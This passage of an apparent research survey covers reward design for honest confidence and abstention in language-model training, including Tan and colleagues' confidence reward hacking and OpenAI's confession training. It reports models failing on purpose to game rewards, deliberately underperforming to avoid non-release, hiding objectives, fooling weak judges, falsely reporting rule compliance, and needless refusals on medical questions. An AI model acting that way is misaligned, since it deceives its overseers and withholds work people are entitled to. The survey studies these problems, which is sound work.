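Adding another criterion could undermine the Brier score's incentive to report confidence honestly. Suppose a helpfulness grader favors confident answers by adding b × q to the reward, where q is the stated confidence. A model with probability p of being right then maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p + b/2. With b = 0.4, a model with a 30% chance of being right would do best to state 50%. Reward models tend to favor high stated confidence, so anyone who combines them with a Brier score should expect models to overstate their confidence.

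### When failing on purpose pays

It is tempting to give the Brier score a larger weight in order to get better calibration. With a weight of k, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one −kc², where c is the stated confidence. A model that states its true chance of being right then earns on average

c − kc(1 − c).

With k = 1, the average reward for an honest attempt is c², which is never negative. With k = 2, it is c(2c − 1), which is negative whenever c is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 if it answered honestly, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

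They removed two sources at random from each HotpotQA question and trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the modified dataset. Their training method did not divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that can push stated probabilities to extremes. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
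| With Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the weight reduced the model's number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. We would expect this if the model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no upper limit, and an honest attempt scores lower on average than a deliberate failure whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

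Models did even worse when they were trained only on a Brier or logarithmic score, with no reward for correctness. Their accuracy was almost zero on every dataset. This is the extreme case Kalai and colleagues described, a model that is always wrong but perfectly calibrated.

Tan and colleagues give three conditions that rule out this kind of hacking:

- Greater confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower the reward for a wrong one.
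- Whatever the chance of being right, the expected reward should be highest when the model states that chance.
- An honest model should earn more, on average, as its chance of being right increases.

The Brier score with k = 2 meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A proper scoring rule that meets the first condition also meets the third exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, even at a stated confidence close to zero. With weight k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed 1.

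These conditions concern incentives and don't guarantee that training will go well. One reward that met all three still cut accuracy on easy problems in DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, from 53% to 33%. A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. The model solved only about a third of the hard problems in BigMath, another math set, so with k = 2 the reward favored giving up on many of them, yet its accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to about zero at every level of difficulty. The model had been right on fewer than half of those problems overall, so if it couldn't tell which ones it would solve, failing all of them was its best policy. Tan and colleagues don't establish when hacking will occur.

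Some of this behavior looks like abstention, since by the end of training the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. With k = 2, an honest attempt is worth making only if the chance of being right is above one half, which is the same guessing threshold as an error penalty of L = 1. A developer who wants the model's best attempt at every question would call this behavior a hack, but one who wants the model to abstain below 50% might welcome it. However, gibberish with zero confidence gets the same reward as "Unknown", so the model has no incentive to admit uncertainty rather than produce gibberish. A reward meant to encourage abstention should recognize it explicitly.

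The damage can also be hard to notice, because overall accuracy can rise during training if the model gives up on only some questions while improving on others. Reporting results separately for easy and hard questions would reveal it.

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) use a confidence reward that doesn't depend on an answer key. The model answers each question ten times and labels every answer "sure" or "unsure". A "sure" label earns a reward when at least five of the ten answers mean the same thing, and an "unsure" label earns one otherwise. An and Xu treat "unsure" as an abstention.

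They noticed that a model could exploit this reward by repeating one wrong answer every time and marking it "sure", so they added a reward for correct answers. That helps when the model has a real chance of being right. But on a question it has no chance of answering correctly, ten identical wrong dates marked "sure" get the same combined reward as ten different dates marked "unsure", because the accuracy reward is zero in both cases. The method still did well on unfamiliar questions. On TriviaQA, which was not used in training, Llama3-8B scored 70.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones, compared with 65.0 for the next best method.

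### Paying side rewards only for correct answers

The fixes so far change how a reward treats correctness and confidence. Gating changes how the other criteria count toward the total, by rewarding them only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues did this with their length reward, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case where simply adding the criteria together had failed.

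Verma trained a small model to search for information before answering. The reward added a correctness score to a bonus for answers that matched the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to imitate careful research, which was easier than answering correctly. By step 1,302, training had collapsed and the model's output was too long. Doubling the maximum length only delayed the collapse, so Verma blamed the structure of the reward.

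The replacement was

reward = F + F × σ(F) × (side score),

where F is the correctness score from 0 to 1, based on how closely the answer matches the reference, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The multiplier F × σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a fully correct one. It rises smoothly so that a partly correct answer still gets some credit for good research. According to Verma, the hacking stopped. A comparison run with an ungated sum did worse, and a run with correctness alone collapsed into constant searching, so the side criteria were useful once the gate controlled them. The tests that removed one side criterion at a time are less informative, because none of them ran to completion.

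If the gate applies to penalties as well as bonuses, a wrong answer no longer loses reward for wasted searches, so training does not discourage them on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Gating only the bonuses would avoid this problem.

The gate removes most of the side reward that a confident wrong answer would get. Suppose an answer normally gets a side reward of 0.6 whether or not it is right. On the birthday question, a random date would then average about 0.603. If the gate gives the 0.6 only to right answers, the average falls to about 0.004. In a group of 16 responses with one abstention and no correct date, every response now gets zero, so training no longer pushes the model away from abstaining.

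But "I don't know" still receives a reward of zero. It has no overlap with the reference answer, so the gate removes any credit it might have received for honesty or clarity. A guess with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.48 on average. With the gate, wrong answers no longer get credit for sounding helpful, but guessing still scores higher than abstaining, as it does on an exam that gives no points for a blank answer.

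Justified abstentions therefore have to pass the gate as well. If a right answer earns 1.6 in total, a wrong one 0 and an abstention A, answering pays when

p > A/1.6.

Setting A to 0.8 gives a guessing threshold of one half.

Deciding which abstentions are justified is harder. Researchers know that declining is right when they have deliberately made a question unanswerable. For ordinary questions, they could use the model's own record of failures, but that record goes out of date as the model learns. If every abstention passes the gate, the model may stop trying. Early in training it gets most hard questions wrong, so abstaining earns more reward than attempting them, and the model then makes few of the attempts from which it could improve. Moon cites a 2026 study in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with an abstention option ended up abstaining every time. Verma warns that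 if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the side criteria. The suggested remedies are to train on worked examples first, give partial credit, or start with easier questions.

### Answers that avoid errors by saying less

A smaller reward for abstaining is less likely to stop a model from trying. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, with a deduction for bad formatting. Under the exam formula, a model should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 10%.

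The results for Qwen3-4B fit this rule fairly well. On SimpleQA, its error rate fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its already low accuracy slipped from 2.7% to 1.8%. On the easier TriviaQA, errors fell from 65.9% to 28.9% while accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. In a second model, errors dropped quickly in the first 40 steps, and accuracy improved noticeably only afterwards. Learning to decline is faster than learning to answer correctly, so a run that stops early may produce a model that declines more often but is little more accurate.

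The caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate run, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, it did not correctly decline any unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt. Users would then not have to ask for honesty, but the behavior would still depend on wording as much as it did in Moon's experiment.

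A model writing a long answer can be cautious without abstaining, by making fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a language model split each long answer into separate claims and check them. An answer earned 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, and lost up to 0.2 if it gave little information. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with 15 claims is then fully supported 46% of the time, and one with five claims 77% of the time. Even after the full deduction, the shorter answer averages 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the longer one with no deduction.

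The models learned to say less. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on three tests of long answers. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims are calculated from the average number of claims and the share with support.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
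| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On FactScore, where most of the original claims were false, the shorter answers contained more true claims and far fewer false ones, partly because the model had learned to refuse about 30% of the questions. On LongFact, where about nine in ten of the original claims were true, the shorter answers contained six fewer true claims and two fewer false ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about three times as much harm as a true one does good. The share of correct claims would rise in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

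The deduction for answers with little detail was one of three countermeasures. Another rewarded the model if a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This did little to lengthen the answers. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's contained so many errors.

The third countermeasure rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three on every test. Counting claims is another side reward for answering, since a false claim adds as much to the total as a true one.

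Applying the exam formula to each claim would avoid that mistake. A supported claim would add 1 to the score, an unsupported one would subtract L, and an omitted one would add nothing. With L = 1, the original LongFact answers would score higher than the shortened ones, about 18 against 14, but on FactScore the shortened answers would score much higher. A model could raise its score by padding its answers with true but irrelevant statements, so the judge would also have to check that each claim helps to answer the question.

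## Rewarding honesty separately from the answer

Error penalties, confidence scores and gates all change the reward for an answer, so honesty still has to be weighed against everything else that the reward measures. In December 2025, OpenAI tried a method that leaves the answer's reward unchanged. Its models write a second output, called a confession, in which they report their own failings, and the reward for this output depends only on honesty.

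### How a confession earns its reward

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess in five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt and gets the usual combined reward.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model writes the report in three parts. It lists every stated or implied instruction and objective that the answer should have met, analyzes whether the answer met each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
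4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties.
5. The training program applies this score only to the confession. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

Barak and colleagues compare rewarding honesty separately to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offense. Suppose a model earns 1 for a confident guess because the grader can't tell that it is a guess. Under a combined reward, admitting the guess would cut the answer's reward to 0.4 and add 0.3 for honesty, for a total of 0.7, so training favors staying silent. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 1 for its answer and earns 0.3 for confessing that it guessed.

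The separation also prevents a model from gaining reward by making an obvious mistake and then reporting it, which it could do if the confession's score counted toward the answer.

But the incentive to guess remains, because a confession changes neither the error penalty L nor the side reward D for answering. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed to

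OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. The 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't mean the model confessed to 95.6% of its failures.

Mitra (2026), in *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, lists results for eight of the 12 tests, and the table shows six of those eight. The last column is calculated from the other two columns.

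| Test | Misbehaved | Confessed when it had misbehaved | Misbehaved without confessing, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 89.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 14.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Secret rule-breaking | 13.7% | 62.8% | 5.1% |
| Hallucination, general knowledge | 50.2% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| Hallucination, facts about people | 38.0% | 81.6% | 7.0% |
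| Following instructions | 4.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The model confessed to less than a quarter of its failures to follow instructions. That test still has a lower figure in the last column than either hallucination test, because the model rarely failed it. The third column is more useful than the 4.4% average for deciding whether to trust a confession.

DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gives averages for all five hallucination tests. Per 100 responses, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2, neither hallucinated nor confessed in 42.2, and falsely confessed to hallucinating in 11. The summary lists unconfessed hallucinations at 2.9, but the four figures then add up to only 95.3. If the other three are correct, this figure should be 7.6, which also fits Mitra's numbers better.

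On that reading, the model confessed after about 84% of its hallucinations and 21% of its other responses. So it had considerable but imperfect information about which answers were wrong, at least when asked to review them. Many of these hallucinations may have been confident guesses rather than "honest mistakes", although the model may have detected some errors only during the review.

A product could use this information by withholding any answer that the model confesses to having made up, so the user would in effect get an abstention even though the model had guessed. About 15% of the remaining answers would be hallucinations, compared with 47% before. If every response without a hallucination was correct, this filter would remove 39.2 wrong answers and 11 right ones per 100. By the exam formula, the filter is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.28 of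 the credit for a right one.

### Whether the training made the model more honest

The separate reward may have contributed little to these hallucination results. According to Mitra, confession rates on the two hallucination tests in the table stayed flat or fell slightly during training. OpenAI's researchers suspect that a model that is mistaken in its answer tends to repeat the mistake in its confession. If so, most of the benefit on these tests came from asking GPT-5 Thinking to review its answer, which it could already do fairly well.

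Barak and colleagues later analyzed a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference.

Results on one test got worse after training. The model had read in its prompt that OpenAI wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes answered questions incorrectly on purpose. After training, it often admitted to the wrong answers without explaining that it gave them to stay under the limit. A confession can therefore be accurate about what a model did but leave out why. For guessing, knowing what the model did is usually enough, because a user needs to know that a date is doubtful more than which reward encouraged the guess.

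It is also unclear whether better confessions mean greater honesty. OpenAI found that almost all the missed failures resulted from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or errors the model hadn't noticed. The team later said in an online discussion that it had found no deliberate omissions before confession training either. The training may therefore mainly have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly. That would be useful, but it would be weak evidence of how a model would respond if it had something to hide.

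### Training with a judge that the model could fool

The most encouraging result comes from the experiment with false word counts, in which a weak language model judged both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the chances of success. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Hacking then earns more. The confession presents a different choice. A false report might also fool its judge half the time, but a model that has cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and the judge only has to check that line. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest report and f the chance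 that it accepts a false one, honesty pays when

h > f.

The judge can therefore be quite unreliable, as long as a true admission is easier to confirm than a false denial is to get past it. Barak and colleagues call honesty the "path of least resistance" in that case.

The team didn't repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so the results don't isolate that reward's effect. Confessions might have improved anyway as the model got better at the trick and at recognizing when it had used it.

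Abhishu tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Over 100 training steps, its confessions about word counts became more honest, while only 3% to 10% of its answers met the word limits. Two changes make this weaker support than it seems. The model didn't discover the trick of labeling sentences with false word counts, so Abhishu's prompt told it to add labels. And a program that counted the words scored the confessions, so the model had no weak judge to fool. (LessWrong, the forum to which Abhishu submitted the work, rejected the post.)

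In the replication, telling models to number every word before reporting removed most of the incorrect confessions, so the models' difficulty was mostly in checking their answers. A model can recount the words in a letter, but it can't verify a stranger's birthday by rereading its answer, so the near-perfect confession rate for word counts may not extend to factual guesses.

### When a false "all fine" is as hard to check as the answer

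Barak and colleagues also posted their argument on LessWrong, where a reader objected that it won't hold for long. The reader described a model that does something wrong that a person would struggle to notice. When asked for a report, the model writes "this is fine", as a person who had seen only the obvious signs would. To reject that report, the judge would have to find the hidden fault, which is as hard as grading the original answer. Honesty would then be "neither privileged by priors, nor easy to encourage, nor easy to verify".

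Another comment in the discussion gave a hypothetical example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. A false report then succeeds 99.9% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time, so h is smaller than f and training favors concealment. Admitting a few harmless flaws would make the false report look more candid.

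The OpenAI team replied that a model can't perfectly predict what the judge will notice, so confessing is usually safer. The team was also exploring two changes: giving the judge more computing time than the model, and heavily penalizing reports that leave out any tampering or judgment call. The penalty has the same effect as a larger L on an exam. If the model loses K when the judge catches concealment, and every accepted report earns 1, a false report in the example averages 0.999 − 0.001K. This is below the honest report's 0.95 only if K is more than 49. A large penalty could work in theory, but the model would very rarely receive it during training.

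The critic agreed that confessions could work well for obvious cheating, where the evidence for them is best. Confessions about factual guesses are harder to check, because without an answer key a judge can't easily tell whether "I was confident of this date" is true. "I wasn't sure of this date" is just as hard to disprove, and a judge looking for uncertainties may accept it more readily. A model could then learn to confess doubt about everything. The 11 false admissions per 100 responses might be an early sign of this, although ordinary confusion could also explain them. The OpenAI team also noticed that its judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which would encourage a model to add doubts.

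With an answer key, the judge could check whether the model had confessed to its wrong answers, but the developer could also penalize those answers directly. OpenAI notes that the method is meant for tasks where nobody has an answer key. The objection is harder to dismiss for those tasks.

### What confessions add to ordinary reports

Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, usually finish with a summary of their work, and these ordinary reports can be unreliable. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the reports of 12 models after they had broken a rule. In the six models that broke rules most, only 1 to 9 of each model's 19 or 20 reports disclosed the violation. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied. The other six models disclosed the violation in most of their runs, so some models give fairly honest reports without being asked separately.

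A confession has a narrower purpose than such a summary, which may also be meant to persuade the user that the work is done. Developers could request a confession before an agent sends a message or runs a program, while there is still time to stop it. They could also use confessions to find training questions that reward guessing and then correct those rewards. But they can't use a confession of guessing to deduct points from the answer, since the model would then be penalized again for admitting uncertainty.

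Confessions can also miss problems that nobody anticipated, because a model may answer only the questions it is asked. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal such problems, and in many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor given the reasoning did better than one given the confession. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could be useful if future models stop reasoning in readable text.

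Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves without a separate reward. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits the mistake when asked. The models later became much more willing to reveal a hidden objective under questioning, even though they had been instructed to conceal it. Questioning them detected hidden objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, compared with 0 for the original models, which lied.

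This training also made models less reliable on facts. A follow-up, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, replaced the supplied wrong answers with the model's own mistakes. That largely solved the problem, but the honesty carried over to other situations much less well. Confession training seems less likely to cause such damage, because the answer still has its own reward for being correct. However, the same network produces both the answer and the confession, so training on one can still change the other, even with separate rewards.

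### Teaching honesty through the ordinary reward

OpenAI has also tried to make the answers themselves more honest. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement-learning mix with invented conversations that tested 15 desirable traits. These included truthfulness, which they define as keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports, and metacognitive transparency, which means making assumptions, uncertainty and corrections visible. The conversations covered subjects from medicine to creative writing, and each came with criteria for a good response.

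This method gives each response one reward and has no second output, but in 5% of the training data that reward measures one of the traits. The developers therefore don't have to weigh honest admissions against helpfulness within each response, though they still have to choose how much of the training to devote to such conversations. The rest of the training may still reward guessing.

The table compares the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the normal mix. The trait scores run from 0 to 1 and come from conversations not used in training.

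| Measure | Normal mix | With 5% trait conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Refusals on medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% |

The model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of honesty, safety and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and the model got significantly worse on three tests. On the 16 tests that used data from real conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points.

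As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from the trait reward rather than from exposure to difficult conversations, and rewarding helpfulness didn't teach the same behavior even in situations designed to call for honesty.

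Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11. But seven of those tests measured the traits it was trained on, and without them the average gain is about 0.06. The difference almost disappears on three of the four tests of deception and scheming, but the gain in truthfulness remains, at 0.167.

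The refusal figures also count safety refusals and admissions of ignorance together. The rise in refusals on medical questions could include many justified abstentions, or the model could have become needlessly cautious. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how often the model guessed on questions it couldn't answer, so the experiment is stronger evidence that rewarding truthfulness improves truthfulness than that it stops guessing.

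Such training depends on the model carrying the behavior over to conversations where nobody rewards honesty, and there is some evidence that it does. When the added conversations were all about health, the model's score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that training with some unanswerable mathematics problems made models decline unanswerable questions on other subjects.

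A model that seeks reward might instead learn to recognize when honesty is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also tested their o3 checkpoints in a scenario where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in reports to a regulator. As with the broken promises, the late checkpoint's honesty depended strongly on whether it believed its grader rewarded honesty. Such a model could be truthful in the 5% of conversations that test for honesty and still guess in the rest. Confessions are less prone to this problem, because the request tells the model that honesty is what matters, and a developer can make the same request after release.

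Training on traits can reduce the number of false claims that reach a user, while a confession can identify some of those that remain. OpenAI hasn't published a direct comparison of the two methods, and the 4.4% for confessions and the 0.542 for truthfulness measure different things. Developers could test the methods together by training four copies of a model: one with neither method, two with one method each, and one with both. They could then count each copy's confident wrong answers and how many of those it admits when asked.
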